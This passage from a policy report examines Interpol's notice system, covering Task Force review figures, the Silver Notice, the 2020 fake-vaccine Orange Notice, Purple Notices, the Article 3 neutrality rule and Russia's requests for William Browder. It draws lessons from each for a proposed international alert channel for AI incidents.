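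Around 2009 Interpol introduced I-link, an electronic system in which bureaus filled in their requests themselves. Other bureaus could then see a request for a Red Notice before anyone in Lyon had reviewed it, which Interpol no longer allows. Article 77 of the data rules still describes a similar arrangement, with pending requests in a database under a special mark. The rules also require a legal review before publication, but an officer who saw the request in the database could act on it even if Interpol had not published it.

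The date when Interpol changed the order is hard to establish. Interpol created the Task Force in 2016 to review requests before the General Secretariat authorizes them, and its *Notices and Diffusions Task Force (NDTF) Factsheet* (2023) states that Red Notice requests stay hidden until they are authorized. The present order therefore dates from June 2023 at the latest, and probably from several years earlier.

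Electronic filing probably also made it easier to request notices. Interpol published 7,678 Red Notices in 2011 and 12,878 in 2016. A draft resolution of PACE (2017), the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, noted the dramatic increase over the previous decade and some members' abuse of the system. Since 2018 the Task Force has also been reviewing existing Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions, including those from before its creation. An AI channel that began by publishing everything and added reviewers later could face a similar backlog.

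### How many requests fail the review

In 2024 the Task Force rejected or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, according to Red Notice Monitor. This was a record, and 54% more than the 1,598 in 2023. Red Notices also reached a record in 2024 but rose by only about 27%, so the increase in requests is unlikely to fully explain the increase in rejections and cancellations.

The figure combines refusals of new requests with cancellations of items that police may have been using for years. The Australian firm Nyman Gibson Miralis found that Interpol's published data for 2024 covered only Red, Green, Yellow and Blue Notices and diffusions, so there is no comparable public figure for Orange or Purple Notices, which would be the most informative for an AI channel.

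Kingsley Napley, a British law firm, points out that such data count only the Task Force's own decisions and leave out deletions that the CCF orders after a complaint. The figure of 2,462 is about 16% of the 15,548 Red Notices of 2024, but this is not a refusal rate, because the 2,462 also includes diffusions, notices of other colours and old notices.

Interpol refuses requests for reasons as minor as a missing date of birth and as serious as an attempt to arrest a dissident. Kingsley Napley gives separate figures for violations of Interpol's constitution. Refusals and cancellations under Article 3, the neutrality rule, rose from 187 in 2017 to 353 in 2021, with a peak of 609 in 2020. Those under Article 2, the human rights clause, rose from 26 to 150 over the same period, although the total number of Red Notices and diffusions fell.

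These increases could mean that governments tried to abuse the system more often or that the Task Force got better at catching them. The published totals don't show which. *Interpol's Problems with Abusive Red Notices Are Not Going Away*, by the London law firm BSQ, notes that the share of alerts that Interpol refused or cancelled was steady or rose slightly between 2018 and 2022. The firm takes this as a sign that abuse remains a concern. All of these firms advise people who want to get off Interpol's lists, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem, but the numbers they use come from Interpol.

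The share of bad requests apparently hadn't fallen by 2022, which suggests that the Task Force hadn't deterred abusive governments. A government loses little by sending a request that fails, and an AI channel would have the same problem if senders faced no consequences for false alerts.

### The Silver Notice: how Interpol adds a colour

Article 73 of the data rules requires the General Assembly to approve any new category of notice. If the notice involves personal data, the Assembly must first get the CCF's opinion. The Silver Notice, which helps countries find criminals' property, is one example of this process.

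Criminals often keep their money outside the country where they made it, and the UN's drugs and crime office estimates that they never lose about 99% of it. In January 2025, Interpol began a pilot of the Silver Notice, to help trace such money, with 52 countries and territories. A year later, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Silver Notices One Year On*, 81 countries were taking part and could send requests to all 196 members.

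Italy requested the first Silver Notice. CityNews' *Interpol has a new tool to track down loot* (2026) reports that Italian police were looking for the fortune of a senior mafia member and believed most of it was abroad. Brazil searched its databases and replied within a few days that it had found apartments, other property and even livestock in the names of the man and his associates. The two countries then began talks about returning the assets to Italy. They have to settle this between themselves because Interpol can't freeze or seize anything, as Lyon Capitale's *A Lyon, Interpol s'attaque aux avoirs criminels* explains.

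Over nearly two years, Interpol published more than 300 Silver Notices and diffusions covering assets worth 2.5 billion dollars. *Crime asset alert goes permanent* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong government's news service, lists roughly 4,000 replies and more than 55 million dollars in assets that police traced or identified. An editorial in The Standard gives much lower figures for the pilot, with 133 notices and 39 countries, which may come from an earlier stage.

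The police found about 2% of what they were looking for, and finding an apartment does not mean recovering it. But the notice costs little compared with the value of a single large seizure, and without it Italy might never have thought to ask Brazil about cattle. Each request brought an average of about 13 replies. The countries that didn't reply may have searched and found nothing, or may not have searched. That difference would matter a great deal for an AI alert, so the sender should use the alert form to ask every recipient to confirm that it has checked its systems, even if it finds nothing.

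The General Assembly made the Silver Notice permanent on 30 November 2026, the first day of its Hong Kong session, and Interpol (2026) announced the result the next day. Interpol calls the vote unanimous. The Standard reports 114 votes in favour, none against and three abstentions.

The Silver Notice could also give governments a new way to pursue their critics. *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (Leung, 2026) gives no figures on abuse but reports a warning from Ben Keith, a lawyer who challenges Red Notices. He considers the Silver Notice good for law enforcement but fears that autocratic governments might use it to hunt down dissidents, journalists and human rights defenders. A list of someone's bank accounts and homes would help a government put pressure on them.

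HK01's *國際刑警大會通過「銀色通報」成第9種永久警報 助鎖定犯罪資產*, a Chinese-language news report from Hong Kong, reports that Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza said Interpol reviews every Silver Notice and diffusion before it goes out. This is stricter than Interpol's treatment of most other colours, and even of wanted-person diffusions.

If Interpol's members wanted a notice for AI incidents, they could follow the same path, with a pilot among willing countries and a vote once there were results. A new category of diffusion would be quicker to create because only the Executive Committee has to approve it. Another possible model is the UN Special Notice, which dates from 2005. Interpol publishes it under an arrangement with the UN, and a similar agreement might let Interpol distribute warnings from a separate AI body, so that its own staff wouldn't have to judge the technical content. All of these options would have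 to fit Interpol's criminal mandate, which may not cover accidents.

The Assembly can also abolish a type of notice. In November 2025 it deleted the rules for a special notice on stolen works of art, which Interpol had not used for many years. A spokesperson told Bromund that the notice had lost its purpose once Interpol created an art database that anyone could search. A shared database of known agents might eventually make routine AI alerts unnecessary in the same way.

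## Alerts about a threat instead of a person: fake vaccines in 2020, AI-enabled crime in 2026

Orange and Purple Notices can warn police about an object or a method even when there is no suspect to look for. An AI alert would often have to do the same. There are few cases to learn from, because in 2024 Interpol published about 140 Red Notices for every Orange or Purple one. A warning about fake vaccines is one of the better documented cases.

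### The vaccine alert of December 2020

On 2 December 2020, Interpol sent an Orange Notice to all 194 members, telling police to prepare for organized crime targeting COVID-19 vaccines, both physically and online. Several vaccines were close to approval, and the pandemic had already led to a wave of opportunistic crime. Jürgen Stock, then Interpol's Secretary General, expected "an onslaught of all types of criminal activity".

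The notice covered the faking, theft and illegal advertising of COVID-19 and flu vaccines, with examples of people who had already advertised, sold and administered fakes. According to Interpol (2021), it also included images of the genuine vaccines and details of authorized shipping methods, which the drug companies had supplied. This was probably the most useful part, since hardly any police officer had ever seen a COVID-19 vaccine.

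But the notice went to police, and a pharmacist or nurse may be the first to spot a fake vial. Interpol stressed that police and health regulators would have to work together, and each country had to arrange this itself.

Interpol also warned the public. Its cybercrime unit had checked 3,000 websites linked to online pharmacies suspected of selling illicit products, and found that about 1,700 contained threats such as phishing. In March 2021 Interpol said that no approved vaccine was for sale online, so people could recognize any vaccine offered on a website as illegitimate without knowing what a real vial looked like.

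### Seizures in South Africa and China

On 3 March 2021, Interpol published a statement headlined "Fake COVID vaccine distribution network dismantled after INTERPOL alert". South African police had found about 400 ampoules, or around 2,400 doses, in a warehouse in Germiston, near Johannesburg, and arrested three Chinese nationals and a Zambian. Police in China had arrested some 80 people and seized more than 3,000 fake vaccines at the group's manufacturing site. Interpol said the arrests came "just weeks after" its notice.

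For South Africa, this is wrong. According to the local police account in TimesLIVE's *Police release details of fake Covid-19 vaccine bust at Gauteng warehouse* (2021), the organized-crime unit had received information that people were smuggling and storing vaccines. Officers watched the premises and raided them the next day, 19 November, 13 days before the Orange Notice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
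| September 2020 | A group in China begins making fake vaccines out of saline solution |
| 12 November 2020 | Smugglers send 600 of the doses overseas from Hong Kong |
| 19 November 2020 | South African police raid the warehouse in Germiston |
| 2 December 2020 | Interpol publishes the Orange Notice |
| November or December 2020 | Chinese police detain the group's leader |
| By 29 December 2020 | Interpol publishes a Purple Notice on the Germiston case |
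| Early February 2021 | Chinese state media report more than 80 arrests |
| 3 March 2021 | Interpol presents both sets of arrests as following its alert |

Health Policy Watch's *Fake COVID Vaccine Distribution Network In China Dismantled After Interpol Alert* (2021) repeated the error, stating that police made the November seizure "as a result of INTERPOL warnings".

It is harder to tell whether the notice helped in China. The group had been active since September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China arrests suspects in fake COVID-19 vaccine ring* (2021). Reports differ on when police caught its leader, a man named Kong. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing Chinese state media, dates his arrest to Christmas Day, while Nigeria's Peoples Gazette, citing Chinese prosecutors, puts his detention in November. If the prosecutors' date is right, the Chinese investigation was well advanced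 before Interpol issued the notice.

Even the later date would show only that the arrest came after the notice. Interpol says its unit for illicit goods supported the Chinese investigation, but the unit could have done that direct casework without a notice. *Amid Shortage, Fake COVID-19 Vaccines Target Vulnerable*, an article in ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, offers another explanation. It claims that the Germiston raid led the Chinese police to the group, but doesn't explain how.

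The vials in Germiston may not have come from Kong's group. Health Policy Watch describes a single ring from China to South Africa, while the Institute for Security Studies' *Fake COVID-19 vaccines seized in SA just the start for Africa* describes the link as unclear. The 600 doses that left Hong Kong on 12 November are far fewer than the 2,400 in the warehouse, although the doses may have been counted differently. The destination of the 600 is unknown, and the South African vials arrived from Singapore.

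The notice can therefore be credited with getting pictures and shipping details to police in 194 countries before most vaccination campaigns had begun, but none of these accounts links a particular seizure to it. It may have stopped frauds that nobody recorded, a general problem in judging warnings. Interpol could have reduced the uncertainty by asking each police force that found fake vaccines whether the notice had helped. An AI alert channel should include that question in its follow-up from the start, because an office that depends on government funding has a reason to claim successes.

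### A broad warning and a precise one

Interpol followed the Orange Notice with a Purple Notice on the Germiston case. HeraldLIVE's *Interpol warns of fake vaccines targeting the desperate in SA* (2020) reported the Purple Notice 40 days after the raid. According to the notice, the import papers listed the vials as cosmetic injections. The vials had come through Johannesburg's main airport, and the sellers had advertised them on the Chinese social media app WeChat.

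A customs officer in Nairobi could do more with this detail than with the general warning, because she could open crates labelled as cosmetic injections. But the detail took longer to arrive, and smugglers who learned of the notice could change the label.

In August 2021, after about 60 cases in 40 countries, Interpol sent all members another alert about vaccines. According to Interpol (2021), fraudsters had approached health ministries and hospitals with fake offers to sell them approved vaccines, often posing as a manufacturer. This alert was based on actual attempts, unlike the one from December 2020, which was partly a forecast.

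It would make sense to routinely send two alerts about an AI incident. The first could go out within the hour with the name of the system and a few signs to look for. Once the company had reviewed its records, the second could explain how the agent got in. Recipients would have to know that the first was provisional, and the sender would have to commit to a date for the second.

### The diet drug DNP

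Interpol had used an Orange Notice for a dangerous substance before. In May 2015 it warned its 190 members about DNP (2,4-dinitrophenol), an industrial chemical that some people take to lose weight, after a woman in Britain had died and a man in France had become seriously ill. DNP makes the body turn energy into heat, and an overdose can kill.

In this case a laboratory finding reached the police through the World Anti-Doping Agency, which coordinates the fight against drugs in sport and is interested in DNP because bodybuilders use it. A laboratory can identify a powder but cannot reach 190 police forces on its own. The agency understood the chemistry and already had contacts at Interpol.

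Researchers who test AI models are in a similar position to the laboratory. They may be the first to find that a model does something dangerous, and they have no direct way to alert foreign governments. The operators of an AI channel could name in advance a few technical bodies whose findings they would accept, so a researcher wouldn't have to convince a duty officer from scratch.

### Purple Notices and the scam centres

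Interpol gives some recent examples of Purple Notices. Kenya requested one after police found more than 5,000 live ants in test tubes and syringes in a hotel room, packed to survive for two months and get past airport security. Colombia requested one about a fake pregnancy belly that held 5,600 doses of cocaine. New Zealand requested one in November 2025 after its police seized 3D-printed bomblets that could be fitted to drones, which an Interpol analyst believed to be the first of their kind.

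The warning about scam centres has a longer record. According to Security on Screen's *INTERPOL Focus*, which reproduces an Interpol article, officers on an operation in South East Asia in March 2022 began hearing about people who had answered fake job advertisements and ended up in Cambodia. Their captors locked them up, took their passports and made them send scam messages to strangers. By June Interpol knew enough to publish a Purple Notice. Interpol analyst Stephanie Baroud then found that victims were coming from as far away as South America and Western Europe, and that West Africa had similar centres.

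In 2023 Interpol followed with an Orange Notice. CoinGeek's *INTERPOL highlights globalization of digital asset scam centers* reports that an operation in 116 countries and territories in November 2024 led to more than 2,500 arrests. The arrests came more than two years after the Purple Notice, and the operation, other police work and press coverage all contributed to them. The notice probably helped police recognize that a person sending scam messages might be a prisoner, but it did not contain the problem. By November 2025, Interpol (2025) was reporting that scam centres affected every continent.

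The Purple Notice came three months after the first reports because Interpol had to establish that scattered cases followed a pattern. The New Zealand notice needed only one seizure. An AI channel should allow a warning after a single incident if the method is new and easy to copy.

Interpol had 820 active Purple Notices at the last published count, including 25 from the first months of 2026. No officer can remember 820 methods, so a warning about a method is useful mainly in the weeks after it arrives, or if somebody can find it by searching for the details of a new case. Colombia makes its notices more useful by regularly publishing simplified versions for the public.

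Two older notices are closer to the problem of an AI agent. In 2013, according to Red Notice Monitor, Norway requested a Purple Notice for the fishing vessel *Snake*, and New Zealand requested one for the *Thunder*. Both ships fished illegally and kept changing their identities. A port officer who looked only for their names would have missed them, so a description had to rely on features that were harder to change. An AI agent can change its account name or network address even more easily than a ship can change its flag, so an alert would have to describe its behaviour, such as the order in which it tries to log in to different services.

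### Whether a state can abuse an alert that names nobody

Unlike a Red Notice, a Purple Notice can't get anyone arrested, so a government can't use it to have police abroad seize an exile. An Orange Notice is less safe from this kind of abuse because it can concern a person.

A warning about a method can still hurt a business. In August 2025, India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, obtained a Purple Notice on alleged money laundering methods involving Crown Minerals Trading Corporation. Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, two lawyers writing for Red Notice Monitor, object that the case looks domestic and that circular trading and shell companies are ordinary features of corporate fraud. They warn that such a notice can damage a firm's reputation and bring in regulators in several countries, and they write that Purple Notices receive much less oversight than Red ones.

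Keith and Davies make a living from challenging Interpol, and the techniques may have been more useful to foreign police than they acknowledge, since laundering through trade often crosses borders. But even if this notice was justified, they are right that a firm can lose customers because of an allegation that no court has tested.

Governments could have several reasons to send a slanted AI alert. The following are possibilities, not documented cases.

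A government might use an alert to damage a foreign competitor. Criminals use every popular AI model, so an alert that described fraud with one American or Chinese model and left out the others could mislead even if every detail were accurate. Hospitals and banks abroad might stop using that model as a precaution.

It might also want to cut off its critics' funding. An alert could describe small cryptocurrency donations through an anonymous messaging app as a method of financing terrorism. Banks in other countries might then block payments to an exiled opposition group that the alert never mentioned.

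A third motive would be to shift the blame for an attack by a country's own spies. Before the victims had finished investigating, the country could warn the world about criminals using a foreign AI agent. Finally, countries can use a Purple Notice to request information as well as provide it, so the replies could reveal which countries had found the same weakness in their own systems.

People harmed by such alerts would also find it harder to complain to the CCF than someone named in a Red Notice would. The messaging app's users would have no file about them to correct and would probably never learn why their payments had failed.

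Other countries can often check warnings about things, which could compensate for this. Reviewers in Lyon can't easily establish whether a man in another country embezzled money, but any competent laboratory can test a vial or a powder. An AI channel could require the sender of a serious alert to include enough detail for technicians in another country to reproduce the failure, which would make it riskier to invent one. Reproducing a failure would not always work, because the company may have changed the model by then, and an incident can depend on circumstances that are hard to recreate.

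### The resolution of 3 December 2026

On the last day of its Hong Kong session, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism by 106 votes to one. News reports don't name the country that voted against it or give its reasons. Delegates from 164 countries attended the session, so 57 countries abstained or did not vote. Their reasons are also unknown, so they can't all be assumed to have opposed the resolution.

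According to press summaries, the resolution calls on members to improve the technical skills and organization of their police, share more information, and issue Purple Notices when appropriate. 世界新聞網's *國際刑警大會在港閉幕 通過AI打擊犯罪決議*, a report in a Chinese-language newspaper, specifies digital forensics and the ability to detect and analyse AI. The summaries mention no deadlines or penalties, and "when appropriate" leaves each country free to decide whether to issue a notice.

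The officials who presented the resolution talked about criminals. Neal Jetton, Interpol's director of cybercrime, said AI makes phone and romance scams easier to run, The Standard reported. María del Carmen Muñoz González, the director of counter-terrorism, said extremists use AI to produce propaganda in bulk. She estimated that radicalizing someone took about 16 months on average in 2022 and now takes perhaps a few weeks.

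Jetton also warned that attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a network so quickly that defenders have little time to fix them. Purple Notices are too slow for such attacks. The one on the Germiston vials may have taken weeks, and the one on scam centres took about three months. A Purple Notice on an AI-assisted attack could help police recognize later attacks of the same kind, but the first victims would need a faster warning.

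### Working with companies

The resolution encourages members to work with technology companies and AI developers through Interpol's existing framework for public-private partnerships. Jetton said this framework has strict legal rules on how companies share data. The reported terms don't require developers to tell the police anything.

Interpol already depends heavily on companies to fight cybercrime. Much of the intelligence behind its enforcement operations comes from industry, according to The Standard. In another Hong Kong report, am730's *國際刑警大會閉幕通過決議 加強合作應對人工智能犯罪*, Jetton attributes most of it to private companies. He gave the example of platforms that rent out ready-made phishing tools. The CyberEX working group brings together about 200 police officers and private partners. It gives countries with few resources access to tools and expertise they might not otherwise get.

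The vaccine alert shows how well companies and police can work together when they want the same thing. A drug company loses money and trust when criminals sell fakes under its name, so it had good reason to send Interpol pictures of the real vials. An AI developer is in a similar position when criminals imitate its website. Its interests are more mixed when criminals misuse its own model, because reporting them to the police helps to catch them but also draws attention to the failure of its safeguards.

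When the developer's own agent has caused the damage, the company has the most useful evidence and the strongest reason to delay sharing it, so voluntary partnerships are weakest in this situation. To get reliable AI alerts, a government would probably have to both require its companies to report such incidents and prevent their trade secrets from being passed on to competitors.

### Failures without a criminal

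The resolution's reported terms all concern people who use AI for crime or terrorism. They do not cover an AI system that causes harm by accident, and the Purple Notices the resolution recommends are limited to criminals' methods.

An out-of-control AI system could fit the broader wording of the Orange Notice, but the alert would still have to fall within Interpol's criminal mandate. The DNP alert didn't test this limit because, although the chemical was dangerous in itself, people were also selling it illegally.

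The distinction between a crime and an accident may matter less in the first few hours. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network can't tell whether a criminal sent it, and police in many countries could immediately open an investigation into unauthorized access and use Interpol's channels. If the developer explained two days later that its agent had acted by mistake, the case for using a police network would become much weaker, just when the company could provide the details that other hospitals needed.

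## The neutrality rule: Russia's requests for William Browder

Interpol can refuse a request even when the alleged offence is an ordinary crime. Article 3 of its Constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". In 2013 Interpol used this rule to refuse help to Russia, which wanted the fund manager William Browder for fraud. An AI alert channel between rivals would probably need a similar rule, and Interpol has applied its own for more than seventy years.

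### Where the rule came from

The idea behind the neutrality rule is older than Interpol. At a police congress in Monaco in 1914, a French official proposed keeping political and military convictions out of a planned international register. In 1930 the International Criminal Police Commission, as Interpol was then called, recommended that its wanted notices cover only crimes with no political character. Both episodes appear in Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to how the General Secretariat applies the rule.

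The 1930 recommendation did not protect the commission from a Nazi takeover. *The Logic of Nazification* (Deflem, 2002) reconstructs the takeover from FBI files and German records. In 1937 the members agreed that the head of the Vienna police would be the commission's president until 1942. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Nazis therefore had to replace only the president, Michael Skubl. They imprisoned him, and a Nazi took over his post.

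When that successor died in 1940, the commission's leaders asked the members to accept Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the German Security Police. Officials from 15 states agreed, fewer than the required two-thirds. The leaders then left the countries they couldn't reach out of the count and didn't count abstentions as votes against. Heydrich announced that the vote had been unanimous and that the headquarters would now be in Berlin. Interpol's own history dates the move to 1941, but other accounts give 1942.

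How much the Nazis gained from this is disputed. *Necessary Reforms Can Keep Interpol Working in the U.S. Interest* (Bromund and Kopel, 2013), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, claims that the Nazis used the commission's files to find Jews and homosexuals. Deflem thinks they were unlikely to have used the files effectively, because the commission had fewer than 4,000 case files before the war and the Nazis had captured much larger national collections. But he also argues that the commission's technical, apolitical character made it easy to take over, since any police force that controlled it could use it for any purpose. After the move to Berlin, the only change the search form needed was a new field for race.

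An AI alert channel would need separate safeguards for the office that runs it, including a voting rule that never counts silence as consent, because a rule about what the channel may carry doesn't protect that office.

After the commission was revived in 1946, its members made explicit that it was non-political. Deflem's encyclopedia entry *Interpol* (2008) calls this the only change to the pre-war statutes. Interpol dates the new wording, which excluded political, religious and racial matters, to 1948.

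Two years later, Czechoslovakia tested the rule. On 24 March 1950, former Royal Air Force airmen hijacked three Czechoslovak passenger planes and flew them to an American airbase in Germany, according to FCAFA's *They Flew to Exile 1950* (2011). Bromund and Kopel describe one plane and ten dissidents, but probably mean the same escape. They report that the commission issued a Red Notice for the fugitives at Czechoslovakia's request, even though the fugitives had received asylum, and that J. Edgar Hoover responded by pulling the FBI out of the commission.

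Deflem confirms that the FBI left in 1950, but he says it left because it suspected that the Soviet Union controlled the commission's Eastern European members, and he doesn't mention the notice. Both explanations could be true, because such a notice would have confirmed the FBI's suspicions. It is less certain that the notice itself caused the FBI to leave.

If the notice did go out, it went out despite the 1948 wording. In 1951 the General Assembly went further and told members never to send requests about predominantly political, racial or religious offences, even if the facts amounted to an ordinary crime in the requesting country. Hijacking a plane to escape a dictatorship fits that description, though Interpol's guide does not link the resolution to the Czechoslovak case. Czechoslovakia and the other Communist members left in 1951 and 1952.

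The present text of Article 3 comes from the Constitution that took effect on 13 June 1956 (Interpol, 1956). Bromund and Kopel present this Constitution as a response to the loss of the United States, which rejoined in 1958. That loss may explain some of the urgency, but most of Article 3's exclusion dated from 1948, and the main addition in 1956 was the word "military".

### When a case is partly political

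Interpol's guide lists some offences as political by nature, including treason, espionage and insulting the authorities, and Interpol normally refuses requests based on such charges alone. Many cases, however, have both a political and an ordinary criminal side. A bomber may have a political cause, and a minister who steals public money may also be a rival of the president. For these cases, Interpol uses the predominance test, which it took from extradition law, to decide which side is stronger.

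Reviewers look at the alleged facts as well as the charge, because the requesting government chooses what to call the offence. Interpol would usually accept a request for someone charged with "undermining State security", which sounds political, if the person had helped bomb a religious site and kill civilians. It would usually refuse a request for someone who led an opposition group at protests after a disputed election, even if the charge was "causing mass riots", which sounds like ordinary crime.

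Interpol's data rules list seven factors. The examples in this table come from Interpol's guide.

| Factor | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the offence | Someone gives military secrets to the enemy | Refusal |
| Status of the person | One country wants another country's serving head of state | Refusal |
| Source of the request | An international court makes the request | Counts in favour |
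| Position of another bureau or international body | The person's own country protests that a corruption case is political | Possible refusal |
| Obligations under international law | Someone illegally exports goods that can be used in nuclear weapons | Acceptance |
| Implications for Interpol's neutrality | A country admits that its secret agents carried out an attack and negotiates with the victim state | Possible refusal |
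| General context | A military pilot is wanted for murder after bombing enemy soldiers | Refusal |

The factors have no fixed weights. When a country seeks the arrest of one of its own former politicians, reviewers often look for personal gain. One former president had awarded a contract by emergency decree without inviting other bids. Interpol published the Red Notice after the requesting bureau reported that he had profited from overcharges of several million dollars. Another former president had made economic decisions that badly damaged the treasury. Interpol refused the request for him because he had gained nothing personally, a coup had removed him, and international financial institutions had supported his measures.

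### How terrorism came in

A strict reading of Article 3 would bar Interpol from most terrorism cases, because terrorists usually have political or religious aims. In 1984 the General Assembly adopted guidelines that allowed Interpol to help in such cases without changing the Constitution. The guidelines kept the predominance test but required reviewers to consider the context of each request. Under current practice, the seriousness of an attack and the status of its victims can outweigh the attacker's political motive.

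Under the 1984 resolution, a country's refusal to act on a request doesn't automatically make the case political. Interpol reports the refusal to the other bureaus, which can draw their own conclusions. This rule would suit an AI channel too, because a government that rejected a warning could record its objection but couldn't suppress the warning for everyone else.

Interpol has narrowed the exclusion further since then. In 1994 the Assembly approved cooperation with the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, so that Interpol could help with cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Interpol had previously treated these crimes as falling under Article 3.

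The older interpretation did serious harm, according to its critics. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Congress Accuses Interpol of Evading Capture of Ex Nazis* reports a complaint by the American Jewish Congress that Interpol would not help catch former Nazi officials. Interpol's reported reason was that helping would involve it in domestic political controversies or racial and religious conflicts.

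In 2004 the Assembly endorsed cooperation on charges of belonging to a terrorist organization. These charges are easier to abuse than a charge of bombing, because a government can call an opposition group terrorist and then prosecute its members without accusing any of them of violence.

### Browder and the two requests of 2013

Browder, a US-born British citizen, ran Hermitage Capital, once the largest investor in Russia's stock market. His dispute with the Russian state became an international campaign over Sergei Magnitsky, a lawyer who had exposed corruption and died in a Moscow jail in 2009. Magnitsky's death led to a serious diplomatic row between Russia and the United States.

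A Moscow court issued a warrant for Browder's arrest in April 2013. The next month, Russia asked Interpol for a Blue Notice to collect information about him, according to *Interpol Rejects Russia’s Bid for Help in Browder Case*, a news report on the Russian Untouchables campaign website. The Independent pointed out that locating him could have been a first step towards arresting and extraditing him.

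Browder complained to the CCF, Interpol's complaints body. On 24 May the CCF concluded that Russia's use of Interpol was predominantly political and recommended deleting the data. The General Secretariat deleted it immediately and informed all member countries (Interpol, 2013).

The charge alone would not have led to that result. *Interpol Rejects Russia's 'Political' Case Against Fund Manager Browder* (Bush, 2013) describes it as a tax evasion case, and Interpol often helps with financial crime cases. Interpol once accepted requests for three businessmen in a case about the illegal funding of a presidential campaign, partly because they had acted in a private capacity. Browder was also a private businessman.

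Interpol's statement gave the conclusion but did not explain how the CCF had weighed the factors. Judging from the test and the public facts, three factors probably counted against Russia: Browder was the public face of a campaign against Russian officials, the request came from the state he was accusing, and the case was part of a diplomatic dispute.

Russia tried again on 26 July, after a court had sentenced Browder in his absence to nine years in prison. The Moscow bureau asked Interpol to help locate and arrest him for extradition, on a charge of "qualified swindling". Interpol decided the same day that its May ruling also covered this charge, and deleted the request.

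The second refusal was harder for Interpol than the first, because Russia could now cite a conviction. If a new charge or court judgment were enough to restart the process, a government could keep filing requests until one was accepted. The earlier decision also let Interpol act within hours. An AI channel would similarly need to link a new alert to any earlier refusal about the same company or system.

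The Russian Interior Ministry demanded an explanation the next day, according to The Moscow Times' *Interpol Asked to Explain Refusal to Track Down Browder* (2013). Interpol said that it had published its decisions only because Russia had made a public statement about the matter. A government that wants any refusal kept private therefore has a reason not to publicize its request, and someone less prominent than Browder might never learn that there was a request to complain about.

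In October 2017 the Russian bureau sent a diffusion instead, which Interpol reviewed and deleted for breaking its rules. A diffusion can reach foreign police before anyone applies the neutrality rule. In May 2018 police in Madrid briefly detained Browder on a Russian warrant, although Interpol said he was not wanted through its channels. Interpol's refusals had not cancelled the warrant, and Russia remained free to pursue it elsewhere.

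### Iran's request for Donald Trump

In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran later sought the arrest of President Trump and other American officials. Interpol's guide describes what is almost certainly this case, without naming either country. In its account, a bureau asked for Red Notices for another member country's president, foreign minister and senior military officers over an attack that had killed one of its own senior military figures.

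The charges included abetting murder, which is normally an ordinary crime, but Interpol refused the requests because they concerned a military operation and a political dispute between two states at a time of high tension. One charge also concerned national security, and most of the officials might have had immunity under international law. Interpol could refuse without deciding whether the killing was lawful or endorsing either government's account.

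### Why rivals can accept the rule

The Iranian case shows the best argument for Article 3. If Interpol had published the notices, the United States might have left or stopped cooperating. If it had instead declared the killing of Soleimani lawful, Iran would have had a similar grievance. By excluding the dispute, Interpol let both countries keep using the network for stolen passports and drug cases without conceding anything about the killing.

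Interpol says Article 3 is meant to protect the organization's neutrality, reflect extradition law and protect individuals from persecution. Because it protects neutrality, the rule also matters to governments that care little about persecution. Deflem considers Interpol's reach among ideologically opposed countries, some on poor terms with each other, one of its central advantages.

There is some historical evidence that the neutrality rule keeps members in Interpol. In the early 1950s, the commission that became Interpol lost the FBI and then its Communist members, after it had reportedly helped one side of the Cold War pursue people who had fled to the other. Russia and Iran, by contrast, stayed in Interpol after it refused their requests. But the Cold War might have split the commission anyway, and Russia may have stayed mainly because its police find the databases useful. The refusals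 show that members can tolerate losing a case under the rule, but they don't establish that the rule is why members stay.

Bromund and Kopel call the lack of meaningful membership standards Interpol's worst feature. They argue that in the long run the United States should try to exclude autocracies from such organizations or found new ones that require democracy or at least respect for the rule of law. Members of such an organization could probably trust each other's warnings more. But if only democracies could join, an AI alert organization would have no direct line to China when a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital's network, or when an American agent entered a Chinese one. The countries that most need a direct line to each other may be ones that would never qualify for the same organization.

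### A fraud charge can hide a political case

Interpol can easily recognize some political requests because the accusation itself is about politics. In 2012 it refused a request from Egypt, which had accused 15 people from organizations with American funding of illegally running pro-democracy programmes.

A fraud charge is harder to recognize as political, and Bromund and Kopel say that autocracies favour accusations of financial crime against their opponents. Reviewers look for personal gain as a sign that a case isn't political, and even a false accusation of embezzlement includes it. Interpol also does not weigh evidence, so reviewers can't reject the accusation just because the evidence seems weak.

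Interpol has to rely on context to judge whether a request is political. It refused to help find a former prime minister wanted for financial crimes who had recently lost a presidential election and remained a major opponent of the government. It also refused a request for a local official accused of taking bribes. He openly opposed the ruling party and had faced four earlier criminal cases after he refused to resign.

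Both men, like Browder, had a visible political role. A factory owner charged with fraud after refusing to sell his business to a minister's cousin might have none, and the reviewers might find nothing in the news to make them suspicious. The predominance test therefore protects famous opponents better than obscure ones.

Reviewers for an AI channel would have a similar blind spot. They might question an alert about a rival's best-known AI company during a trade dispute, but not one about a small foreign start-up that competed with a firm close to the sender's government.

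### Judging governments without saying so

Interpol's refusal to help Russia implied that Russian police were using a fraud case for political ends. Russia's Interior Ministry evidently thought the refusal needed justifying. Yet Interpol says it doesn't assess guilt, and that a country's general human rights record isn't in itself a reason to deny a request.

In practice the reviewers have to form a view of the requesting government. They can consider its political and human rights situation as context, and in a war or similar conflict they may decide that its bureau is not a neutral source. The CCF has the same difficulty, and the International Bar Association notes that it has to safeguard individual rights although it is neither a court nor an investigative body.

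The factor that gives weight to other countries' objections is also awkward, because it can reward a government for protesting. In one case, a country wanted a foreign agriculture official for smuggling protected wildlife, and the official's government objected publicly. Interpol accepted the request, partly because the objection was unlikely to cause a major political crisis. This implies that a protest more likely to cause such a crisis might have helped the official.

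Interpol doesn't always give in to such pressure. It accepted a request for a former head of military intelligence wanted for drug crimes, even though his arrest had caused a diplomatic crisis. But for AI alerts, the country most likely to protest would often be home to the company that ran the agent. Reviewers should consider its objection if it contains technical evidence, such as records showing that another company's system was responsible. They should not consider the diplomatic consequences of ignoring the objection.

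### The gravest disputes fall outside the channel

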